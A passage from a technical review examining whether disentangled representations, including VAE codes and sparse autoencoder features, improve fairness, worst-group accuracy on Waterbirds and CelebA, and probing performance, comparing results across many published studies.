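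*CAD-VAE* (2025) uses separate parts of the latent code for the target attribute, the sensitive attribute, and the information they share. It makes the first two parts independent given the third, which is close to the conditional independence that Funke and colleagues proposed. The paper reports fairer predictions and more controllable image editing, which are different from worst-group accuracy.

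### Fair predictions can still fail a group

Much of the evidence that disentanglement promotes equal treatment comes from a 2019 study by Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*. They trained over 90,000 predictors on more than 10,000 representations. Each predictor had to identify one factor while another was treated as sensitive, as sex or ethnicity would be in a decision about a person.

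Their unfairness score measures the same shift in predictions as the one in Nai and colleagues' later reanalysis. For a prediction ŷ and a sensitive factor s, it is the average over the values of s of

TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

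Codes with higher DCI disentanglement tended to give lower unfairness, although the reanalysis found that unfairness was more closely linked to informativeness. The factors in the study were independent, so any unfairness came from prediction errors. For example, a predictor that often mistakes red circles for squares, but rarely mistakes blue circles for squares, will label red objects as squares more often than blue ones, even if both colours have the same mix of shapes.

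Low unfairness doesn't imply high worst-group accuracy. The table illustrates this with several hypothetical classifiers that predict shape. Colour is the sensitive factor, and the four combinations of shape and colour are equally common.

| Classifier | Unfairness | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 100% |
| Right on 70% of images in every group | 0 | 70% |
| Always right on red objects, guesses on blue ones | 0 | 50% |
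| Calls everything a square | 0 | 0% |
| Calls red objects squares and blue objects circles | 0.5 | 0% |

The first four classifiers are equally fair by this measure because each labels equal shares of red and blue objects as squares. The measure doesn't account for whether those labels are correct, but it does detect the classifier that relies on colour.

The two measures can conflict when factors are correlated. In the toy training set, 95% of red objects are squares, compared with 50% of all objects. A classifier that labels every image correctly therefore has an unfairness of 0.45, and it would have to mislabel some images to reduce that to zero.

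In their experiments with correlated factors, Träuble and colleagues used a related score based on the mutual information between coordinates and factors. Unfairness between the two linked factors rose with the strength of the correlation. Training on image pairs reduced it drastically, in some cases to zero. This is good evidence that the code no longer mixed the linked factors, but it does not show how accurately a classifier would classify the rare combinations.

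### A comparison of nineteen methods

The studies so far mostly compared disentanglement methods with one another. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared a β-VAE with 18 other methods for making image classifiers robust, across more than 85,000 trained models.

The experiments used six image sets. Four were well known in disentanglement research: dSprites with added colours, Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB. The other two were Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and iWildCam, a set of animal photographs from fixed cameras. In each set, one attribute was the label and another was the nuisance. On Camelyon17, for example, the classifier had to detect tumours, and the nuisance was the hospital that supplied the image.

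The training data differed from the test data in one of three ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** the training set contained all the images in which the nuisance matched the label, such as red squares and blue circles, plus a small number N drawn from the uncorrelated distribution. N was at least 1, because with no exceptions it would be unclear which attribute was the label.
- **Rare attribute values:** the training set contained only N images with certain values of the nuisance, such as blue.
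- **Missing attribute values:** certain values were absent from training altogether.

Every combination was equally common in the test data for the controlled comparisons. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reused these three shifts as the basic cases in its experiments.

For the β-VAE, Wiles and colleagues trained the encoder without labels, froze it, and trained a four-layer network on its codes. The main competing methods used much more information. ImageNet pretraining took a classifier already trained on a very large set of labelled photographs and fine-tuned the whole network on the new task. Learned augmentation trained a generator to change only the nuisance attribute of an image, for example by recolouring a red square. The classifier then trained on images with randomly chosen nuisance values, which breaks the correlation. The generator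 requires a nuisance label for each training image.

| Condition | Approaches that worked best overall |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Learned augmentation, followed by ImageNet pretraining and standard image alterations |
| Rare attribute values | ImageNet pretraining |
| Missing attribute values | ImageNet pretraining and standard image alterations |
| Small training sets | ImageNet pretraining and learned augmentation |

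The standard alterations were random crops and colour changes. No approach was best in every case. For instance, pretraining did not help with the spurious correlation on Camelyon17, and colour changes made tissue classification worse.

Wiles and colleagues grouped disentangling with domain generalisation and adaptive methods, and concluded that these more complex approaches brought "limited improvements, if any" across the image datasets and distribution shifts they tested. *Distribution Shift in Practice*, a blog post discussing the study's charts, calls the β-VAE "comparatively brittle" when some attribute values are rare.

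This is the broadest direct test of the robustness claim among the controlled studies, and its result is discouraging for the β-VAE as a practical tool. It is less decisive about disentanglement itself, because the β-VAE learned from the same skewed images as the classifier and its penalty favours entangled codes when factors are correlated. Wiles and colleagues also compared accuracies without comparing how well each encoder had separated the label from the nuisance. Finally, the network on top of the frozen code was a type that gains little from separate coordinates.

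The comparison with pretraining was also uneven. Training on the new task could change all the pretrained network's weights, while the β-VAE's encoder stayed frozen. The pretrained network also received larger images, 224 by 224 pixels rather than 64 by 64. Most importantly, ImageNet pretraining depends on labels, so its success shows that a representation learned from a large and varied collection is useful, but not that it can be learned without supervision. Wiles and colleagues listed self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, as a question for future work.

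They also reported average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. All combinations were equally common in their test set, so the rare groups count for much more than they would in the training distribution, but the average can still be high when a classifier fails on one group. With three shapes and three colours, a classifier that is always right in eight of the nine groups and right 10% of the time in the ninth has an average accuracy of 90%.

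Model selection may also have lowered accuracy on the rare groups. The spurious-correlation tests used the version of each method that did best on validation images with the same skew as the training set. Using the nuisance factor improves accuracy on such images, so a version that relied on colour could have been chosen over one that relied on shape before either was evaluated on the balanced test set.

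## Worst-group results on photographs

Wiles and colleagues scored methods by average accuracy. Research on worst-group accuracy itself mostly relies on two collections of photographs, Waterbirds and CelebA.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its makers cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another, so that the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. CelebA is the collection of celebrity faces that Funke and colleagues also used. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the misleading attribute is sex, because nearly all the blond people in the photographs are women. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, list the group sizes:

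| Group | Training images | Share of training | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
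| Blond man | 1,387 | 1% | 182 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, as colour did in the toy set of squares and circles. The correlation in CelebA is more lopsided. Only 2% of the men and 24% of the women in the training set are blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is only weak evidence for it. A classifier that relies on sex will therefore mainly misclassify blond men.

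Ordinary training does badly on the worst group in both Waterbirds and CelebA. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. After ordinary training, its average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, was 98.1% on Waterbirds and 95.3% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy was 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA.

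The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varies a good deal between studies. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 62.6%, while Liu and colleagues report 72.6%. Because baselines can differ by ten points, comparisons within a single study are safer.

### What ordinary codes already contain

A supervised encoder can ignore the bird if the background predicts the label well enough. An encoder trained without labels has to represent the whole image, so it might keep both. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with one supervised encoder, three self-supervised ones (BYOL and two related methods) and four autoencoders, including an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE.

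Shi and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted two linear classifiers, or *heads*, to its codes. They trained the first head on images with the same correlations as the encoder's training set, and the second on a small amount of out-of-distribution data. If the second head does much better on new images, the codes contain useful information that the first head did not use.

One of their tests used artificial images that pair a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a plane. The digit always matched the photograph in the training images, but the pairing was random in the test images. The table shows how accurately each head identified the photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

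| Encoder | Head fitted on matched pairs | Head fitted on random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 50.5% | 79.7% |
| β-VAE | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Self-supervised (average of three) | 51.3% | 86.1% |

The supervised encoder lost nearly all information about the photograph, because the digit was enough to predict the label. The unsupervised encoders kept much of that information. But with a head fitted on the matched pairs, all of them did no better than guessing. The classifier used the photograph, which was the harder feature, only after it was trained on examples in which the photograph and the digit did not match.

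The advantage was smaller or absent on real images. On FMoW, a set of satellite photographs grouped by world region, worst-group accuracy with the second head was 35.6% for the supervised encoder, 29.6% for the self-supervised ones and 22.8% for the autoencoders. When Shi and colleagues selected training images so that region and label were perfectly correlated, the self-supervised encoders did slightly better than the supervised one (26.9% against 25.7%), and the autoencoders fell to 18.3%.

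Comparing the β-VAE with the ordinary VAE also gives a rough test of the disentangling penalty, and the β-VAE had no consistent lead. The two had the same worst-group accuracy on the original FMoW images, 21.7%. The β-VAE did better on a version of FMoW with a weaker artificial correlation (21.4% against 18.7%), but its average accuracy was lower on tissue images from several hospitals (87.1% against 88.1%).

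Supervised encoders usually keep more information than the digit experiment suggests. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained without any examples of the rare groups, had 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced groups reached 94.7% on grey backgrounds, so the first two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

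Some of that information could have come from ImageNet, since these networks were pretrained. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on images that combine an easy digit with a harder picture. When the digit and the picture were perfectly correlated in training, the networks got 0% accuracy in the worst group. But if the picture was a piece of clothing, a linear classifier fitted on balanced data could identify it accurately from the network's features. The classifier failed only when the pictures were cars and trucks and the correlation was perfect, which agrees with the result for Shi and colleagues' supervised encoder. At a correlation of 99%, it could identify the cars and trucks too.

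If the features are already there, only their weights need to change. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression, using images in which all the groups are equally common.

They drew balanced samples from the validation set, each with all the images in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other groups. Each sample has 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. They repeated the fit on ten such samples and averaged the weights.

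| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Training on a balanced subset | Training images | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training images | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | Validation images | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Retraining one layer on a few hundred balanced images matched its worst-group accuracy, although nothing in the procedure separates birds from backgrounds. Ordinary training had already learned features containing the information needed to classify the birds, and rebalancing was enough to make the model use it. However, the new layer was trained with an L1 penalty because there were more features than images, so it may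 have benefited from any features that happened to track only the bird.

A stronger encoder can close much of the gap without group labels. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues fitted ordinary linear classifiers to three frozen encoders on the standard Waterbirds training set. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% with a ResNet-50, 83.5% with RegNetY, which has a much longer code, and 88.5% with the self-supervised DINOv2.

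DINOv2 learned its representation without labels, and the classifier on top was trained only on the usual skewed training set. Its result is therefore good evidence that unsupervised representations can help the worst group, but not that disentanglement is the reason. Darbinyan and colleagues looked for coordinates in DINOv2's representation that responded mainly to the background and found no distinct set of them. The three encoders also differ in architecture and in what they learned from, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training without labels.

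### Cutting out the spurious part

Darbinyan and colleagues mainly asked whether someone who knows exactly which feature is spurious can delete it from a pretrained code. They used a segmentation model to outline the bird in every training image, then measured how strongly each coordinate depended on pixels inside and outside the outline. They ranked the coordinates by the difference, kept those that depended most on the bird, and fitted a linear classifier to them.

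With the ResNet-50, keeping the best 100 of 2,048 coordinates raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. With RegNetY, keeping 350 raised it from 83.5% to 88.0%. These gains depended on the original axes, since choosing a small number of coordinates in the same way gave clearly worse results after a random rotation of either representation. The coordinates of these two representations therefore partly separate bird from background, even though neither model was trained to do this. With DINOv2, keeping 700 coordinates made no difference, and keeping 100 lowered worst-group accuracy to 79.8%.

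Deleting coordinates was not enough, so Darbinyan and colleagues learned a linear transformation that separates the code further, into three blocks. One predicts the bird type, another predicts the background, and the third holds whatever else is needed to reconstruct the original code. A penalty discourages dependence between the first two blocks. They trained the transformation on a version of the training set in which repeated images made all four groups equally common. This made bird type and background uncorrelated, so the penalty did not conflict with the data. They then fitted a classifier to the bird block alone.

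| Encoder | Whole code | Background coordinates removed | Bird block | 20 main directions of the bird block | Whole code, balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 67.7% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| RegNetY | 83.5% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 88.5% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 94.6% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of the best achievable score. They computed it by fitting a linear classifier to the original, unseparated code on part of the test set, where land and water backgrounds are equally common for each kind of bird. Separation came close to this score but did not exceed it. The comparison favours the classifier fitted to test images, because they include many more birds on unusual backgrounds than the training set does. But the transformation required a group label for every training image and a rebalanced training set. The paper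 does not report how well a classifier performs when fitted directly to the original code on that rebalanced set, which would have shown how much the separation added.

Chroma-VAE does without group labels by assuming that the spurious feature is the easiest one to use. Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *Chroma-VAE*, noticed that networks with little room for information tend to store the shortcut first. They divided a VAE's code into two blocks and trained it as follows:

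1. The decoder reconstructs the image from both blocks.
2. A classifier predicts the label from the first, usually small block only, so this block fills up with whatever predicts the label most cheaply.
3. The second block carries the rest of the information that the decoder needs.
4. After training, a new classifier learns to predict the label from the second block, and the first classifier is thrown away.

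The first experiment used coloured digits. In the training data, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time, and shape only 75%. The link between colour and label was reversed in the test data. A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 17.8% |
| VAE trained without labels, then a classifier on its code | 11.4% |
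| Chroma-VAE, first block | 14.5% |
| Chroma-VAE, second block | 72.4% |

The method in the second row is close to the one in the original hypothesis, and it did worse than ordinary training. The VAE's code included the digit's shape, but training encouraged the classifier to use colour. Increasing the disentangling penalty lowered Chroma-VAE's accuracy, to 62.8% with β = 10 and 49.4% with β = 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and shape caused the drop.

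For CelebA, Yang and colleagues made the hair-colour task harder by removing all blond men and non-blond women from training. Chroma-VAE had a worst-group accuracy of 54.4%, compared with 29.4% for an ordinary classifier. These figures are not comparable with results on the standard training set, which contains all four groups. On chest X-rays from two sources with different rates of pneumonia, Chroma-VAE raised worst-group accuracy from 10.3% to 57.8% but lowered average accuracy from 85.0% to 59.9%. They attribute this loss to the VAE's difficulty in modelling X-rays, which left useful features out of the code.

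Separation clearly produced this result, since the training procedure never rebalances the groups. But the method can discard the right block only if the shortcut is simpler than the core feature. Yang and colleagues say Waterbirds may not meet this condition, because a whole background can contain a lot of information.

In Liu and colleagues' superclass-guided method, a word determines which block to discard. Given the phrase "a bird", CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, produces a map of the parts of the image that match the phrase. The method trains a β-VAE whose code has two blocks, each with its own classifier, and compares CLIP's map with maps of the regions each classifier relies on. Training pushes the first block towards the regions that CLIP highlights and the second towards everything else. At test time, only the first classifier makes predictions.

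| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, 95% correlation | Waterbirds, 100% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | No | 86.5% | 62.1% |
| Superclass-guided | No | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.2% | 56.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | Yes | 89.7% | 48.2% |

Correct-n-Contrast uses a first network's mistakes to guess which images belong to rare groups, then trains a second network to give images of the same class similar representations. On the standard set, it and the methods that use group labels did better than the superclass-guided method. When the rare groups were missing from training, the superclass-guided method did much better, because the other methods had no examples of those groups to rebalance. Disentanglement is most useful in this case, when it adds information that the labelled images lack.

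The information comes more from CLIP than from the disentangling penalty. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the model an ordinary VAE. On another data set, which contains small and big dogs, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they increased β. On photographs of cats and dogs in different surroundings, giving more weight to CLIP's map also helped up to a point, and it mattered most where the training and test images differed most.

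Liu and colleagues also trained and tested an ordinary classifier on the bird regions alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, lower than that of several methods that use the full Waterbirds images. They see this as a possible sign that researchers have tuned their methods too closely to the benchmark.

### Separating concepts to rebalance the data

A separated representation can also be used to sort the training images instead of serving as the classifier's input. CoBalT, a method introduced by Arefin and colleagues, uses the representation to help identify rare combinations, then shows them to a separate classifier more often.

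CoBalT first uses slot attention, without labels, to divide each image into a few parts called *slots* (four on Waterbirds). Two copies of the network receive differently altered versions of an image, and one learns to predict the other's slots. CoBalT then assigns each slot to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of concepts. Some concepts are recognisable, such as water or trees, and an image can have several.

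The second stage trains an ordinary ResNet-50 on images drawn in a special order. For each draw, the sampler picks a concept at random, then a class within that concept, then an image of that class. It favours classes that are rare within the concept:

p(class y | concept c) ∝ (1 / number of images of class y with concept c)^λ

Suppose one concept covered exactly the images with water backgrounds, 1,057 of waterbirds and 184 of landbirds. Landbirds make up only 15% of these images, but with the default λ = 1, the sampler would draw one 85% of the time. The classifier would then train on many examples in which a water background does not indicate a waterbird.

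CoBalT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.6% to between 89.0% and 90.6%, depending on how Arefin and colleagues chose the final model. On CelebA, CoBalT raised it from 47.7% to between 81.1% and 89.2%. CoBalT learned its representation without labels, but the gain comes from rebalancing the training data, and the final classifier's internal representation can still be as entangled as before.

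The sorting works best when the label and the misleading attribute occupy different parts of the image, as a bird and its background do. Arefin and colleagues suggest that this is why the benefit is smaller on CelebA, where evidence about sex is spread over the face and hair. Gains were also small on a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced the test backgrounds with ones from random images, accuracy was about 80%, compared with 79.2% for ordinary training.

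The June 2026 method of Zhao and colleagues, called D2CP, tries to find the misleading attribute with a representation designed for disentanglement. It starts with the concept vectors of EncDiff, one of the diffusion methods from the few-label comparison. It then guesses which concept is spurious:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from all the concept vectors, using the skewed training data.
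2. Select the images in each class that this classifier labels most confidently, and average their concept vectors.
3. Find the concepts that contribute most to the classifier's decisions in both classes, and treat them as spurious.
4. Use those concepts to give every training image a guessed attribute, such as male or female.

Like Chroma-VAE, this procedure assumes that a classifier trained on skewed data relies mainly on the shortcut. On CelebA's training set, the guesses were right for 98.7% of blond women but only 50.3% of blond men, the group that matters most for worst-group accuracy.

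The second stage adapts a frozen image transformer in two branches, one for the label and one for the guessed attribute. Each branch removes from its features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. For example, if the attribute classifier uses only the second of two coordinates, the label branch changes (1, 1) to (1, 0) before making its prediction. Both branches train with group DRO on the guessed groups. They also use a second set of guesses from XRM, an earlier method that infers groups from the errors of trained models, without disentangling.

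Zhao and colleagues switched these components on and off, which makes it possible to compare rebalancing with separation. The scores are worst-group accuracies.

| Groups guessed from | Branches with projection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | No | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| Diffusion concepts | No | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| XRM | No | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| Both | No | 86.9% | 88.9% |
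| Diffusion concepts | Yes | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| Both | Yes | 90.8% | 91.8% |

Rebalancing with both sets of guesses accounts for about three quarters of the total gain on Waterbirds and nearly nine tenths on CelebA. XRM's guesses alone worked as well as those from the disentangled concepts. Adding the concepts to XRM raised the score by 4.2 points on CelebA but only 0.6 on Waterbirds, less than the variation between runs. The projection added 3.9 and 2.9 points in the full method. Without XRM, it helped on CelebA but lowered the score on Waterbirds.

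In another test, the two-branch model received the true attribute instead of the guesses from the concepts, again without XRM. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, so the quality of the guesses was a major limit there. On CelebA it rose only from 88.7% to 89.8%.

### Supervision and model selection

Many of these methods are described as needing no group labels, but often this means only that they train without them. They may still use group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The table lists which labels each method used in the experiments above.

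| Method | Use of class labels | Group labels in training | Group labels for model selection | Text or segmentation model | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised codes with a new head (Shi and colleagues) | Head only | No, but labelled out-of-distribution images | Labelled out-of-distribution images for the real photographs | None | New data for the head |
| Retraining the last layer | Encoder and head | Yes, on validation images | Yes | None | Rebalancing |
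| Deleting background coordinates | Final classifier | No | Not stated | Segmentation | Separation |
| Linear transformation into blocks | Transformation and classifier | Yes | Not stated | None | Separation learned on rebalanced data |
| Chroma-VAE | Code and classifier | No | Optional | None | Separation |
| Superclass-guided | Code and classifier | No | Yes | CLIP | Separation |
| CoBalT | Sampling and classifier | No | Optional | None | Rebalancing |
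| D2CP | Finding the spurious concept, and classifier | No | Yes | None | Mostly rebalancing |

The original hypothesis allows labels for the final classifier but not for the representation. By that standard, Shi and colleagues' self-supervised and autoencoder codes are unsupervised, as are the first stages of CoBalT and D2CP. Chroma-VAE is not, because class labels determine what goes into each block. Of the methods with an unsupervised first stage, only CoBalT has results obtained without group labels at any point. It improves worst-group accuracy by using its learned concepts to guide how training data is sampled.

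Using group labels to select a model can greatly improve worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. In the comparison by Arefin and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.5% when group labels were available for selecting the model. It was 40.6% when the model was selected by average validation accuracy, which is lower than the 47.7% for ordinary training.

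CoBalT scored 81.1% on CelebA when selected by average accuracy and 89.2% when selected by accuracy on the worst of its inferred groups. On Waterbirds, selection by average accuracy was enough to reach 90.6%. The makeup of the validation sets probably explains why average accuracy worked better on Waterbirds. Each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water in the Waterbirds validation images, so a model that relies on the background also has a poor average. Balancing the set this way required knowing the background of every image. In CelebA, blond men are under 1% of the validation images and barely affect the average.

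D2CP's reported lead over earlier methods that train without group labels also calls for some caution. The lead was 0.93 points on Waterbirds, 0.70 on CelebA, 1.49 on coloured digits and 4.70 on photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. Zhao and colleagues took most of the competing scores from the original papers, some of which used a different network. They also left out CoBalT, whose 90.6% on Waterbirds is close to D2CP's 90.8%. D2CP was also sensitive to the number of prompts, the trainable vectors it adds to the frozen transformer. It scored 90.8% on Waterbirds with 10 prompts, but 86.7% with 5 and 87.9% with 15.

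The smallest test groups are also too small to reliably rank methods with similar scores. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, a lead of 0.70 points amounts to little more than one photograph. At 90% accuracy, the standard error from having only 180 images is about 2.2 points, although some of this error cancels out when methods share a test set. The smallest group in the cat and dog photographs has 65 test images, so if it is the worst group, a lead of 4.70 points amounts to about three photographs.

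## Sparse autoencoder features of large pretrained models

DINOv2's representation gave good worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but Darbinyan and colleagues found no distinct set of coordinates in it that tracked the background. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to separate the factors mixed together in such a representation after the large model has been trained. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to express the model's internal activations using a few active features from a very large dictionary.

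### The objective and what it rewards

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents a token by a vector x, called its activation. In the basic design, as set out by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the SAE computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is one *feature*, and the matching column of W_D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

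‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values, and λ sets how strongly they are penalized. The columns of W_D have a fixed length, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking h and lengthening the columns to match, without changing the reconstruction.

Suppose a concept moves the activation by one unit in some direction. A feature pointing in that direction reconstructs this change with a value of 1. Two features pointing 45 degrees to either side need a value of 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, so the L1 penalty favours giving the concept its own feature. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop this penalty and keep only the k largest feature values for each input.

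Research on SAEs is based on a present-day form of the original hypothesis. The training data is unlabeled, each feature is meant to represent one concept, and researchers hope to reuse the features for tasks they did not have in mind when training the SAE. An SAE's latent code is very different from a VAE's. Most of the VAEs in the earlier experiments had ten latent dimensions, all available for every image, whereas SAEs often have between 16,000 and a million features, of which perhaps 20 to 200 are active at once. Scores such as MIG and DCI cannot be computed for SAEs trained on language models, because there is no list of the true concepts in a language model.

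A large dictionary does not necessarily require many labels. In the earlier selection example, 219 labels were enough to find the one useful coordinate among a million.

But sparsity does not always favour separate concepts. Karvonen and colleagues describe *feature absorption*, which can occur when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". If the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, using separate features gives a sparsity penalty of 2 for every pig, while a single feature that points between the two directions gives a penalty of only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours learning one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. A probe that relied on the "mammal" feature would miss every pig, and deleting that feature would leave some information about mammals behind. Independence penalties have a similar problem with correlated factors.

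### Probes on 113 data sets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the largest test of whether SAE features help with later tasks. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no text classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence logically follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used activations from Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and published SAEs for that model. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

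They built each SAE probe in three steps:

1. Run the SAE on the activation of the last token in each training text.
2. For every feature, compare its average value on positive and negative examples, and keep the k features with the largest differences (usually 16 or 128).
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those features.

The five baselines trained on raw activations were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. Each had ten candidate hyperparameter settings. The metric was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

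To measure the value of SAEs to a practitioner, Kantamneni and colleagues calculated how much test AUC changed when SAE probes were added to a toolkit of methods, which they called a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and evaluated it on the test data. Choosing this way avoids trying many SAE probes and reporting one that did best on the test set by luck. It works only if the validation data resemble the test data, so for noisy labels and shifted inputs they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

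| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly lower average AUC |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
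| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | Direct | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted inputs | Eight tasks with altered test texts | Direct | Often worse than logistic regression |

The test with few labels comes closest to testing the sample-efficiency claim, and in theory the SAE probes had a good chance of doing well on it. Their L1 penalty could exploit separate features, whereas the L2 baseline is rotation-invariant and used 3,584 raw coordinates. SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks in some conditions, but adding them did not raise the average test score.

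One likely reason is that the features do not match the concepts in these tasks closely enough. The SAE probes improved when they used more features, and when the SAE itself allowed more features to be active at once, which suggests that the relevant information was spread over many features. An SAE also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it changes the information available to the probe as well as the axes. The experiment therefore tests existing SAEs and cannot show how well a perfectly separated code with the same information would perform. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary linear probes.

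### Why the features failed on shifted inputs

The eight shifted tasks were harder versions of two language tests, three tasks with texts in another language, and three with altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Kantamneni and colleagues considered whether the SAE probes did poorly because they relied on spurious features or because the right features failed on the new texts.

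To test the first, they took three tasks on which the SAE probes had done badly and asked a language model to describe the top eight features for each. A second language model ranked the descriptions by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant features. Cutting the eight features to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. Those gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift, so spurious features were not the main problem.

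The second explanation fits one task very well. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room", and one feature did so with an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French test texts. The feature was inactive on the French phrase. It seemed to represent a concept but partly depended on the language. VAE encoders failed similarly when they incorrectly encoded familiar shapes that appeared in unfamiliar positions.

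### Earlier successes and stronger baselines

In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Bricken reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed a baseline on one data set. Those probes used each feature's largest value across all the tokens in a text, rather than its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a better baseline, which learns how much weight to give each token's raw activation, and the share fell to 8.7%.

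Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for SAE features on safety-related data sets. They used all the features and reduced each to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this comparison, too, used only single-token baselines. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, reducing features to on or off did not help significantly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The out-of-distribution examples were new *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The team had expected a sparse probe on good SAE features to be less likely to overfit to minor spurious correlations. Instead, linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, and the SAE probes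 did worse. The task was easy enough to leave little room for SAE probes to show an advantage, but that doesn't explain why they did worse. In an earlier progress update, the team had listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. After these results, it decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

Kantamneni and Engels were more open to future work on SAEs in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They thought it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious SAEs, as long as nobody took this as evidence that current ones work well.

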